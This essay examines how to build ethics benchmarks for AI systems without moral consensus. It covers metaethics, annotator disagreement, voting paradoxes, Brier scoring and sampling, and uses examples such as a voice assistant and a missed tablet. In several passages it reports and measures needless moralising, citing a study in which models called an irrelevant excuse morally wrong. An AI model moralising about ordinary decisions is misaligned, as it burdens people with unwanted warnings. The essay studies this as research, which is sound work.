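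Moral realists attribute much moral disagreement to disagreement about other things. Two people may differ over the death penalty, for example, because only one thinks it deters murder. A benchmark builder can deal with this kind by stating the relevant facts in the test item. The harder kind would persist among well-informed people who reasoned carefully and had nothing to gain. One possible example is that white people in the American South are more accepting of violent responses to insults than white people in the North, but the philosophers who proposed it, including Stich, call their conclusion tentative. Nobody knows how much moral disagreement is of this harder kind.

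Realists can also accept that some moral questions have no correct answer, perhaps because the values involved cannot be compared. A benchmark builder who took this view would have a ground truth for only some items.

Even if a moral question has an answer, a benchmark's builders may not know it. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. If she is right, builders don't know the answer to an evenly contested question. But her principle doesn't rule out knowing claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children. A partial benchmark could start from these claims. Its items would still need to be more specific, and people who agree that parents should look after their children may disagree about leaving a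 ten-year-old home alone for an evening.

The third premise also depends on how one defines realism. LaCroix and Luccioni mean facts that hold independently of anyone's views, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that some philosophers would leave that condition out. Suppose someone thinks an act is wrong if it breaks rules her society would endorse after careful reflection. She believes in moral truths that depend on people's minds, and she could in principle check an answer key against them. LaCroix and Luccioni would probably object that she is benchmarking social conventions, but on her view morality consists of the conventions her society would endorse on reflection, and their argument gives her no reason to change her mind.

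### Tests that need no moral facts

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a vision system can learn to recognise unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that pictures of unicorns are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, a benchmark builder could at most collect accurate data about preferences, values or conventions.

Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense can still check whether a horoscope program puts Mars in the right house. Similarly, an error theorist, who thinks no act is really wrong, can check whether a care robot follows the care home's privacy policy, or whether it treats two patients differently for no reason that it can state. These are tests of compliance and consistency. LaCroix and Luccioni's objection applies only if the builder then claims that the robot is ethical.

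Some researchers have begun to design tests along these lines. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure a model's moral competence by structural conditions, without using human answers as a baseline and before anyone has decided which values the model should have. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scores how well a model can defend its verdict, so a model can score well on either side of a dilemma. The researchers took 200 dilemmas from the part of MoralChoice where neither action is clearly preferable. They identified the type of argument the model used for its verdict, then asked the model a fixed set of critical questions for that type.

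Neither approach can rule out a cruel machine that is consistent and articulate. A model's defence of its verdict may also be good but have little to do with how the model reached it. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that none had checked whether a model's stated reasons were the ones that produced its answer.

### Rare situations

The fourth premise rests on what engineers call the long tail, the very large number of situations that are individually rare. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that training data can't include them all and that a machine in use will eventually encounter one that was missing from its data. A chess program that handles a strange position badly loses a game, but a machine whose options include immoral ones may hurt somebody if it makes a similar mistake.

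This is a reason to expect failures, but a test can still measure how often they happen, just as a driving test can assess a driver without covering every junction. Suppose a robot handles 3,000 randomly drawn cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the result is good evidence that the rate is lower. But a robot that makes 1,000 such decisions a day could still make a mistake on most days, and one of them might be serious. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that no test score can guarantee safe behaviour, but their premise doesn't show that the score measures nothing.

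The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of what the robot will meet. Existing ethics tests don't meet this assumption, because they use cases such as forum posts and trolley problems, which weren't sampled from a care robot's work. A builder could record a real week of that work and draw cases from it, but would still need a rule for which decisions to include.

### Values in place of ethics

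LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers ask how well a system is aligned with some set of values, instead of whether it is ethical. They say that values are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who uses the word has to explain which values they mean and whose they are. They describe alignment as a problem of delegation, in which someone, the principal, hands a task to a machine. The delegation can go wrong if the machine's objective differs from what the principal really wants, or if one of them has information the other lacks.

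In the case of the voice assistant and the missed blood-pressure tablet, it is unclear who the principal is. The woman may value her privacy, the son who pays for the assistant may want to know that she is safe, and the manufacturer may want to avoid complaints. LaCroix and Luccioni worry about commercial interests in particular. People might prefer to buy a car that always protects its passengers, so a company could have a reason to build one even if swerving into a barrier would be more ethical.

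What people value certainly varies, but realists and their opponents dispute whether anything is valuable regardless of what people think, so LaCroix and Luccioni have not left metaethics behind as completely as they suggest. A system could also be perfectly aligned with a racist's values. Still, their proposal does make claims easier to check. For example, a realist and an error theorist could together test the claim "This assistant does what residents of this care home want in cases about privacy."

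In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) read the argument in this milder way, as showing that ethical benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values and contexts. The two, both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of three parts of the ETHICS dataset. They thought that 17 per cent of the utilitarianism items and 8 per cent of the deontology items needed more context to be answered correctly. A benchmark builder can add that context whether or not moral realism is true.

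### Why unanimity proves little

A benchmark builder can't avoid metaethics by using only items on which everyone agrees. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people can't make actions right by agreeing that they are, any more than they can make bombs safe that way. Realists believe this because they think moral facts don't depend on opinion. Many of their opponents also want to be able to say that a whole society got something wrong.

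Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. If a thousand annotators learned a rule from the same schools, films and churches, their unanimous answer shows mainly that they had similar upbringings. Mackie's explanation of disagreement also applies to agreement. If people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they live that way, their agreement is no sign that they have discovered anything. A unanimous item can still help test whether a machine will behave as people expect, because their expectations are the ground truth for that test.

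### Scoring what is reasonable

Snoswell and colleagues start from the idea that people can disagree without any of them being unreasonable, which the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. They think that most moral problems above a certain complexity have several reasonable answers. They would therefore test whether a model behaves like a reasonable person instead of scoring it against one correct answer. A reasonable agent, in their account, reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Such an agent is predictable enough for people with different moral views to cooperate with it. They note that Rawls's own idea of the reasonable was narrower and that he applied it to politics.

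Dennis and colleagues similarly want a benchmark to allow a range of acceptable outcomes. They add that this doesn't commit them to the view that ethics is relative. A moral realist, who thinks there are facts about what is right, can also accept this scoring rule as a way of being fair to people who don't yet know those facts.

Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 28 measured consistency, but only ten assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Later in their survey, they describe the assessment of reasonableness as untouched.

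It is difficult to decide which answers are reasonable. A benchmark builder might count an answer as reasonable if enough informed people give it, but the accepted answers would then depend heavily on the cut-off. In the PhilPapers Survey, 13 per cent of philosophers supported the less popular answer in the switch case, and 22 per cent did in the footbridge case.

| Minimum support | Accepted in the switch case | Accepted in the footbridge case |
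|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both answers | Both answers |
| 15% | Pull the switch | Both answers |
| 25% | Pull the switch | Don't push |

The lowest cut-off makes it impossible for a machine to fail either item, while the highest again allows only one correct answer per item. Whatever the cut-off, the number of people who hold a view doesn't make it reasonable in Rawls's sense, because a large majority can hold an unreasonable view.

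People also disagree about how to reason morally, so a benchmark that grades reasoning instead of verdicts still favors some moral views over others. According to one of the prompts in *MoReBench*, a response should weigh competing values, show humility about difficult trade-offs and not subscribe to any particular moral theory. Many philosophers would approve, but a strict Kantian subscribes to a theory, and someone who settles moral questions by consulting scripture may not think there is a trade-off to be humble about. Both would lose marks for how they reason, whatever their conclusions.

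Some actions are easy to rule out. If the woman misses her tablet, the machine could defensibly message her son, stay silent or ask her again, but not post the news to a neighbourhood group. Hardly anyone would object to a test that failed a machine for posting it. Such a test would catch gross errors, but it would not separate good machines from adequate ones, and a machine that picked at random among the four options would pass three times in four.

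### Four meanings of "consensus"

People who say that ethics lacks a consensus, or that a benchmark should rest on one, may mean quite different things.

| Kind of consensus | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | What most people in a group think | Whether they are right, and who belongs in the group |
| Expert agreement | What a theory implies, and which arguments fail | Questions on which experts are divided |
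| Overlap between theories | What to do without knowing which theory is true | Which theories to include |
| Acceptance of a procedure | Which answer to use for now | Whether the answer is right |

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that none of these removes the need for moral judgment. They divide a machine's moral reasoning into three stages: evaluating the options by their morally relevant factors, working out which options are permissible, and choosing one. At each stage, the machine may have to combine several things into one, such as different values, theories or people's opinions. Combining people's opinions, they argue, only moves the moral work of weighing values into decisions about whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to add them up.

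Majority opinion can even contradict itself, a problem that Snoswell and colleagues also raise. Suppose Eva, Femi and Gita agree that a decision is an ethical matter only if it affects somebody else and blame could be appropriate. They vote on a robot's charging schedule. Gita thinks the schedule affects nobody, but that ruining an expensive battery would be blameworthy.

| | Affects somebody else? | Could blame be appropriate? | Ethical matter? |
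|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Femi | Yes | No | No |
| Gita | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority votes accept both conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. A builder could use the vote on the conclusion or derive it from the votes on the conditions, and would get opposite results. Baum and Slavkovik point to a related theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet three modest-looking requirements at once: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking two options without regard to a third, and not letting one person dictate the result.

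They also ask whether a majority should decide at all. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block it, and a poll of other users seems irrelevant to that. The woman who did not take her tablet could also say that a poll is irrelevant to whether her son should be told.

Expert agreement is more useful when the question falls within the experts' field. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the crowd's labels on 19 per cent of the utilitarianism pairs they checked. But those labels record which of two situations is more pleasant, and a philosophy degree doesn't make anyone a better judge of that. They are more convincing when they object that many utilitarians don't think pleasure is all that matters, and that obeying rules is compatible with utilitarianism as well as with deontology.

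**Overlap between theories** avoids having to choose one. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves accept that different theories often recommend the same action, though possibly for different reasons. Baum and Slavkovik give a formula for acting when unsure which theory is right. The value of an action a is

u(a) = the sum, over every context c and theory v, of Pr(c, v) × v(a, c),

where Pr(c, v) is the probability that c is the real situation and v is the right theory, and v(a, c) is how good the action is in that situation according to that theory. If every theory rates one action above another in every context, that action has the higher total whatever the probabilities are. An item with this property is about as safe as a benchmark item can be. If the theories conflict, the result depends on the probabilities and on how one theory's units compare with another's, and both are open to dispute.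 Adding one more theory to the list can also destroy an overlap.

**Acceptance of a procedure** requires the least agreement, because people can accept a process as fair and still think it produced the wrong answer. It gives a builder authority to use an answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. Somebody also has to design the procedure and decide who takes part. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that, without agreement on moral principles, the best available option is a process that has explicit assumptions and remains open to challenge and revision.

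### When people dispute the questions

LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is about verdicts and applies less neatly to ethical significance, partly because realists and their opponents both take significance for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism says that the debate assumes a shared set of moral claims, and that it is "strikingly hard" to specify which claims belong to that set. Even LaCroix and Luccioni rely on a boundary between moral and non-moral decisions when they say that a chess opening is not a moral decision under any definition.

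"Recharging is an ethical matter" can mean at least two things. It may mean that some way of recharging would be wrong, or that there are moral reasons for or against it. An error theorist must then say that the sentence is false, and that the same is true of every other decision, which would leave an ethics test with no items. Or the sentence may mean that people treat recharging as an ethical matter, which a survey could settle even if there are no moral facts. If the benchmark's builder makes only this second kind of claim, error theory is less of an obstacle to choosing items than to scoring them.

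The available evidence suggests that the choice of items matters in practice. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin checked a random sample of 100 deontology items and judged that 18 did not test ethical reasoning, because anyone who knew what was physically impossible could answer them. The share in the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 27 per cent. These are two people's judgments, but they suggest that a crowd and two philosophers would build noticeably different tests.

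Several of the replies to LaCroix and Luccioni are weaker when the disagreement is over which decisions count as ethical. Even if a scoring rule accepts two answers to an item, a single total score must either include the recharging item or leave it out. A machine that decides consistently may still overlook privacy every time. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* uses 200 dilemmas to test how well a model defends its view of problems that someone else had already identified as moral.

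Weighting moral theories by their probability can make a decision count as moral even when it is almost certainly morally neutral. Suppose a builder is 99 per cent sure that the timing of a robot's recharging makes no moral difference, and 1 per cent sure of act-consequentialism, on which charging now is slightly better than charging later. The first view rates the two options equally, so their ranking depends entirely on the second, and recharging counts as a moral choice. If builders also used this weighting to choose a benchmark's items, nearly every decision would qualify, because something would be at stake under some theory with a small chance of being true.

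Baum and Slavkovik's example shows how easily someone can drop a morally relevant factor before combining the factors. A content moderation program must decide whether to censor "Napalm Girl", the photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. They first list several morally salient features, including that the child, now a woman, is still alive. Their table, however, has only three factors: the picture shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is historically important. The first is a point for censoring the picture and the other two are points for allowing it. If an option needs two points in its favour, only allowing the picture is permissible. If the woman's interest in privacy also counted as a point for censoring, both options would be permissible. The example is only meant to illustrate their method, but they do not explain why they left that factor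 out.

The same thing can happen when people combine their lists of features. In the case of the missed tablet, Ana and Ben think health and privacy both matter, Chloe thinks only privacy does, and David sees no moral feature.

| A feature counts if | Features that count | Ethical matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone names it | Health and privacy | Yes |
| More than half name it | Privacy | Yes |
| Everyone names it | None | No |

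The majority's list matches Chloe's, although the other three people disagree with it. If the assistant used that list, it would not send the message, because the only feature on it counts against sending. A direct vote on whether to send it would tie, with Ana and David voting one way and Ben and Chloe the other. Under the unanimity rule, David's empty list alone removes the case from the test.

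## Building an evaluation set without a consensus

A benchmark builder can keep the answers of Ana, Ben, Chloe and David separate, record who gave them, and score a machine in ways that don't require the four to agree. This takes more planning than collecting dilemmas, because the builder first has to decide what the test is for.

### Four questions to answer in writing

Dennis and colleagues describe four challenges that they think no existing benchmark addresses. One is to specify which ability the test measures. A machine can judge the moral qualities of an option, compare options or choose one. These abilities are distinct, since a chatbot that judges a request to be wrong may still carry it out.

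The builder also has to say whether the machine will act or advise a person who will act, because the right thing for a person to do may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. Hal's dilemma about the insulin calls for advice, since Hal is the one who would break into Carla's house.

The other two challenges concern the morally salient features the machine should consider and the range of answers the builder will accept. Dennis and colleagues want machines to explain their choices in terms of these features, partly so that someone who disagrees with a choice can still see that the machine made it competently. They accept that this won't suit every design. A weapons system that follows the laws of war may refuse to hit a cultural site simply because a rule forbids it.

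For the voice assistant and the missed blood-pressure tablet, the answers might look like this.

| Challenge | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Ability tested | Noticing ethical matters, and choosing what to do |
| Use of the output | The assistant acts by itself |
| Salient features | Health, privacy and the woman's control over her own care, plus any that annotators add |
| Acceptable answers | Ask her again, stay silent or message her son, but don't tell the neighbours |

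The builder should also state the criterion of ethical significance. *Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis, lists the lack of real inclusion and exclusion criteria among the main faults of current benchmarks. A builder could tell annotators that a decision counts if it might benefit or harm somebody, or let them use their own criteria. If annotators are given the criterion, any remaining disagreement is about how it applies, for instance whether a message to the woman's son would harm her. If they use their own, their answers also reflect differences between their criteria. With enough annotators, the builder could do both and compare the two groups. Stating the criterion lets readers who reject it see which results to discount, though it doesn't make the inclusion rule neutral.

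### Sampling ordinary decisions

The items should come from decisions the machine will face. Suppose an assistant being tested makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 30 are about telling somebody something and 970 are about volume, timing and power. A random sample of 200 would contain only about six of the first kind. The builder can instead draw 100 of each kind and weight the two groups 3 to 97 when estimating anything about all the decisions together. Sorting the decisions this way requires only a description of what the assistant did, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones count as ethical.

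Dennis and colleagues recommend first describing the kind of machine and the information it would realistically have. For the missed tablet, that information is the time of the reminder, the lack of a reply, the woman's settings and perhaps her record for the past week. The assistant has no information about whether she has fallen or has taken the tablet and forgotten to say so. The people in the recordings must agree to this use, and the builder may have to change details that identify them.

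The finished set should include decisions that nearly everyone considers non-moral, because only these can test whether a machine moralises needlessly. It should also keep decisions whose moral status is contested, most of which a unanimity filter would remove.

### Labelling significance before the verdict

Annotators can label each decision in two stages. First, they read the record, say whether the decision is an ethical matter, with "unsure" as an option, and list the features that led to their answer. They see the possible actions only in the second stage, when they say which they would accept and which they would prefer.

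May, Flek and Welch (2024), in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, suggest refining the first question by asking whether a judgment comes from moral reasoning, social norms or personal preference. They reached this conclusion after having 30 people annotate 898 statements from the Norm Bank, the data behind Delphi. One statement is about offering a seller $1,500 less than a car is worth, which some people may see as morally wrong and others as negotiating.

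Everyone should answer the second question, including people who saw no ethical matter. Suppose ten annotators consider the missed tablet.

| | Prefer to message the son | Prefer to stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ethical matter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Not an ethical matter | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Most people would send the message, but most of those who see an ethical matter would not. People like David, who see this as a notification setting, determine the majority answer. A dataset with one aggregated label per item would hide this difference, and so would one that collected verdicts only from people who saw an ethical matter.

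The builder should therefore store each annotator's answers together under a code, along with background information relevant to the decision. For this assistant, relevant background would include whether the annotator is old, lives alone or has looked after a parent.

The first question may prompt people to find an ethical matter. To estimate this effect, the builder could ask a separate group only what the assistant should do and why, and count how many mention ethical considerations.

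### Scoring an item that divides people

Six of the ten annotators see an ethical matter in the missed tablet. Model A puts the probability of an ethical matter at 1.0, and Model B puts it at 0.6. If the builder scores them against the majority label, both count as correct. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers who take such splits seriously need to look beyond accuracy against a single correct label.

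The Brier score does so by measuring squared error. It compares the model's probability, p, with the answer of one annotator drawn at random, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If a share q of the annotators say yes, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Lower is better. The two models score

A: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The formula equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term, 0.24 here, comes from disagreement among the annotators, and no single probability can score below it. The first term is the squared distance between the model's probability and the annotators' split, which is 0.16 for A and zero for B. Because the score squares errors, it is particularly sensitive to overconfidence, as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) points out.

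Researchers use several versions of this score, and results from different versions are not comparable. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which is about content moderation, compares a model with one annotator's label at a time, as in the calculation above. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compares a model with the whole label distribution and sums the squared differences over the labels, which would give A 0.32 and B zero.

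A model can predict how annotators split but be wrong about which annotators gave which answer. It might correctly predict that six people in ten see an ethical matter, but predict that David does and Ana doesn't when the reverse is true. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues ran a contest (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) with separate tasks for predicting the label distribution and each annotator's answer, using data on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) calculates a score for each annotator before averaging, which also makes it possible to check whether a model does much worse for some people than for others.

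A model can match the annotators' split and still be wrong. Suppose ten care-home managers consider a robot that moves a resident's chair away from the window without asking her, and nine see no ethical matter. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.09, while one that gives 0.9 scores 0.73, about eight times worse. The second model may still be right, because the managers may have overlooked something, and a panel of residents might have agreed with it. The builder should therefore follow LaCroix's advice and report the score as a fact about the annotators' opinions.

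### Missed issues and needless moralising

On items where nearly everyone agrees, a model can miss an ethical matter or flag one where there is none. The builder should report the two error rates separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a serious problem with one of them.

The proportion of ethical decisions in the original sample matters because it affects what share of a model's warnings are needless. Suppose that 40 of a robot's 1,000 daily decisions clearly raise ethical issues and the other 960 clearly don't. A model that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly would flag 38 decisions from the first group and 48 from the second, so more than half of its warnings would be needless despite its 95 per cent accuracy. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, only about one warning in 20 would be needless.

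A model can also get the verdict right but moralise in its reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for a verdict on each of 500 items from the ETHICS dataset and, for most items, a reason from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88 or 89 per cent of verdicts. In one item, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says no because they walked him yesterday. The annotators all rejected this excuse as irrelevant to the duty, but several models rejected it as morally wrong.

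For the items about duties and excuses, the annotators most often gave "irrelevant" as their reason (38 per cent), while the three models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The evidence is limited because only five annotators took part, all from a broadly Central European background. Machidon and colleagues also picked items that seemed to depend on moral considerations, so their results don't show how often the models would moralise about decisions with no apparent moral stakes, such as a robot's charging schedule.

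The results also need dates. Dennis and colleagues point out that a company can change a chatbot's weights, safety rules or hidden instructions without changing its name. They recommend that testers record the date and all the settings, store the outputs and repeat the test later to measure drift. If a model's rate of missed issues rose from 5 to 8 per cent between March and June, the stored outputs would show which answers had changed. Several runs on each date would help separate a real change from random variation. The annotators' answers need dates too, because people's views of what is ethical change.

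### What existing designs give up

None of the benchmarks that Dennis and colleagues describe follows this whole procedure, but several don't rely on one correct verdict per item. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) has no correct answers. GPT-4 wrote its everyday conflicts, based on actions from Social Chemistry 101, and listed the people affected and the values behind each of two options. The benchmark measures which values a model's choices favour.

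*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), a later study that uses this dataset, gives the example of Emma, who is deciding whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure is associated with honesty, courage and four other values, and silence with self, independence and privacy. If a model chooses disclosure, the researchers infer that it prefers the first group of values to the second. But the model might have chosen disclosure for honesty alone, or to protect other people, a reason that is not among the listed values.

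GPT-4 wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas, and Chiu and colleagues dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them. They then drew 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360. The filtering and sampling keep the analysis manageable but remove unusual concerns. To avoid exposing outside annotators to upsetting material, they themselves compared 90 of the dilemmas with 30 Reddit posts, and judged about half to be similar. Every item is a conflict between values, so the set cannot test whether a model recognises a decision with nothing at stake.

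*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) starts from real dilemmas but prompts a language model to name the single dominant value behind each option. If a message to the son would protect both the woman's health and his peace of mind, the model would have to leave one out.

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduces UniMoral, a dataset with separate labels for successive stages of a moral decision. Annotators working in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish chose between two actions. For part of the dataset, they described the consequences and rated the ethical principles and other factors behind their choice. They also completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

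UniMoral has no question about whether a situation is a moral matter, but its annotators did rate how much each of eight factors, including morality, law and politeness, had influenced them. A low rating for morality could mean that the person did not see the decision as a moral one, so the ratings might be a useful, if indirect, source of data on significance. On average, morality was the strongest factor in every language, which is unsurprising because the scenarios came from psychological tests of moral reasoning and from Reddit forums about moral conflicts.

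UniMoral's six languages also give less variety than they seem to. Kumar and Jurgens prepared the scenarios in English and translated them by machine, with human checks, so only the judgments came from speakers of each language. Hindi speakers, for example, could not add a situation that English speakers would never think of as moral. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) incorrectly describes both the scenarios and the judgments as collected independently in each language.

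Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass*, allow for uncertain verdicts by giving each action a score and treating scores near zero as morally grey. The score is a weighted sum of ratings for the action's consequences, the principles it upholds or violates and the intention behind it. For killing one person to save five in the trolley problem, they calculate

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.23.

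The width of the grey area depends on the context. It is the sum of a default for the field of ethics and the standard deviation of the sizes of the three weighted terms. The trolley case is classed as medical ethics, which has a default of 0.2, and the standard deviation here is about 0.06, so the threshold is about 0.26. The action's score of −0.23 therefore falls in the grey area, although it would count as morally wrong under the default alone. Letting the five die scores −0.59 and remains wrong.

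Aijaz and colleagues chose the defaults after consulting ethicists, and the verdicts are sensitive to them. A default of 0.15 would have made killing the one person wrong as well. The design also puts decisions with no moral content in the same grey area as morally ambiguous ones. A chess opening with neutral consequences, no principle at stake and no moral intention would score zero and count as grey. This matters less for their dataset, which consists of ambiguous cases from Reddit, but a care robot's ordinary decisions would often score near zero because nothing moral was at stake.

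In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues score models on how closely their answers match the spread of human verdicts. They collected 51,776 judgments of 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" and asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The best result, from a panel of several models, was an average difference of 22 percentage points, rising to about 30 where people were most evenly split. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in kidney allocation, where models can seem aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

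Russo and colleagues reduced the panel's difference from 22 to 8 points by giving models samples of the values that forum users tended to mention for each topic. This is good evidence that instructions can make a model's answers more varied in the way people's are, but weaker evidence that the model understands the individual dilemmas better.

Repeated questioning can also give an inconsistent model a perfect score. A model that said yes six times in ten would match the annotators on the missed tablet exactly, but an assistant that worked this way would treat the same event as an ethical matter on some evenings and not on others. It would be better to ask the model once to estimate the share of people who would say yes, and to test separately whether it acts consistently.

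None of these designs has a direct label for ethical significance.

| Design | Who chose the situations | Nearest thing to "not an ethical matter" |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDilemmas | GPT-4, from crowd-written actions | None |
| UniMoral | Psychologists, Reddit users and a language model | A low rating for morality as a factor |
| Moral Compass | Reddit users | "Morally grey" |
| Russo and colleagues | Reddit users | "Acceptable" |

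Russo and colleagues removed the forum's code for cases where nobody is to blame, although it would have been a closer match than "acceptable". They did so because the two codes they kept made up nearly all the judgments.

### Cost and small groups

Asking many people about every item is expensive. Kohli tested how many annotators are needed by training language models on items that 100 people had each labeled, and varying how many of those labels were used. About ten annotators per item gave most of the benefit for matching the label distribution, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disputed. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli does not expect the exact numbers to carry over to other tasks. Still, a builder who wants to identify contested items should probably plan for more than ten annotators per item.

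May and colleagues report that their annotators took an average of 47 minutes to answer 100 short questions and earned about $12.75 an hour, or about ten cents an answer. At that rate, asking 30 people two questions about each of 1,000 items would cost about $6,000. If each person needed three minutes per item to read a realistic record and answer both questions, the cost would be about $19,000. A company could afford either amount, but a student would find it harder. Neither estimate includes the cost of finding suitable people and preparing the records.

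Language models would be cheaper annotators, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that earlier research found their disagreements only partly match people's. A builder could save money by asking five people about every item and another 25 about the items that split them. All five would agree on some contested items by chance, so the builder should also ask another 25 people about a random sample of the unanimous items.

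Small groups of annotators are a harder problem. When six of ten annotators see an ethical matter, the share of the population they came from who would see one could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent. UniMoral has three annotators per scenario in each language, and if people are really split 60 to 40, all three will agree 28 per cent of the time. May and colleagues' percentages imply that they had one annotator from India and one Muslim annotator, and they acknowledge that they had too little data to relate judgments to demographics. More items would not help, because the number of annotators would stay the same.

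A builder can do better by choosing a few groups that the decisions affect and recruiting enough people from each. For the assistant, 50 older people who live alone and 50 adult children of such people would be more useful than 100 people from everywhere. The builder could then publish a label distribution for each group and make no claims about other groups. Detailed profiles of the annotators may help less than expected. Kumar and Jurgens gave three small language models the annotators' answers about their moral values, and the models still did not predict the annotators' choices significantly better than chance.

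### Bad majorities and pass marks

Recording the full label distribution preserves minority views, but a model can still score well by predicting a harmful majority view, such as that a robot may ignore residents with dementia. The builder could add a short list of requirements that annotators can't vote to remove, such as never concealing an injury, and justify each by argument or law. These requirements would reflect the builder's own moral views, but anyone could read the arguments and object to them. An objection from a single annotator could also trigger a review, because an annotator who notices a problem that nine others missed would be outvoted.

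Developers have a different complaint, which is that they can't use a label distribution to decide whether to release a product. The Brier score has no natural pass mark either, because the best possible score is 0.24 on an item where people split 60 to 40 and 0.09 on one where they split 90 to 10.

A pass mark makes more sense for the uncontested part of the set, where the builder can set maximum rates for missed issues and needless moralising. *Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* uses medical cases that rules and regulations have partly settled, so the test has firmer answers. It also estimates each model's worst-case performance by varying the context around the questions. This lowered the models' scores and sometimes changed which model did best.

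Worst-case scoring is sensible when one failure could hurt somebody, but the pass mark has to depend on how many versions each item has. If an item has ten versions, a model that handles each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

On contested items, the builder can fail a machine for actions outside the acceptable range and report its other choices without grading them. A care home could then choose the assistant whose behaviour suits its residents. Deciding how many needless warnings are worth tolerating to avoid one missed fall is also an ethical decision, and the people who will live with the machine have a better claim to make it than the builder does.

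### Who should maintain a shared set

Dennis and colleagues want the machine ethics community to maintain a shared benchmark, with lasting resources for its upkeep. They say it should be "broadly sourced and consensual". Since people don't agree on the answers, or even on which decisions belong in the benchmark, the consensus would have to be about the procedure. Goodwill alone may not be enough to sustain it, as the open collection of dilemmas that Bjørgen and colleagues started appears to have grown little since 2018.

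The contest that Leonardelli and colleagues ran is a more promising model. It was the third in a series that began in 2021, and its organisers come from several universities and a research foundation. They released the data in a common format with every annotator's label, and published the test labels only after the contest ended. More than 130 groups registered for the second contest and 30 submitted predictions. The third was smaller, with 15 teams, so interest can fall even in a well-run series. But regular contests give researchers a reason to use the data and organisers a reason to update it.

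A similar group could maintain an ethics set, with a panel of people affected by the machines deciding what to add and hearing objections. Developers would have to take part, because they hold the records of what their machines decide. They could help pay for the work, but they shouldn't choose the items, since a company could make its product look better by leaving out decisions the product handles badly.

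The maintainers would also have to keep some items secret for a time, so that developers can't train their models on them. Russo and colleagues, who faced this problem with their Reddit posts, had a model rewrite every post and kept only the 7 per cent that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. But outsiders can't object to secret items or notice what is missing. One compromise is to publish each year's items, labels and reasons for inclusion once the next year's set is ready, along with a list of the decisions that the panel considered and left out.
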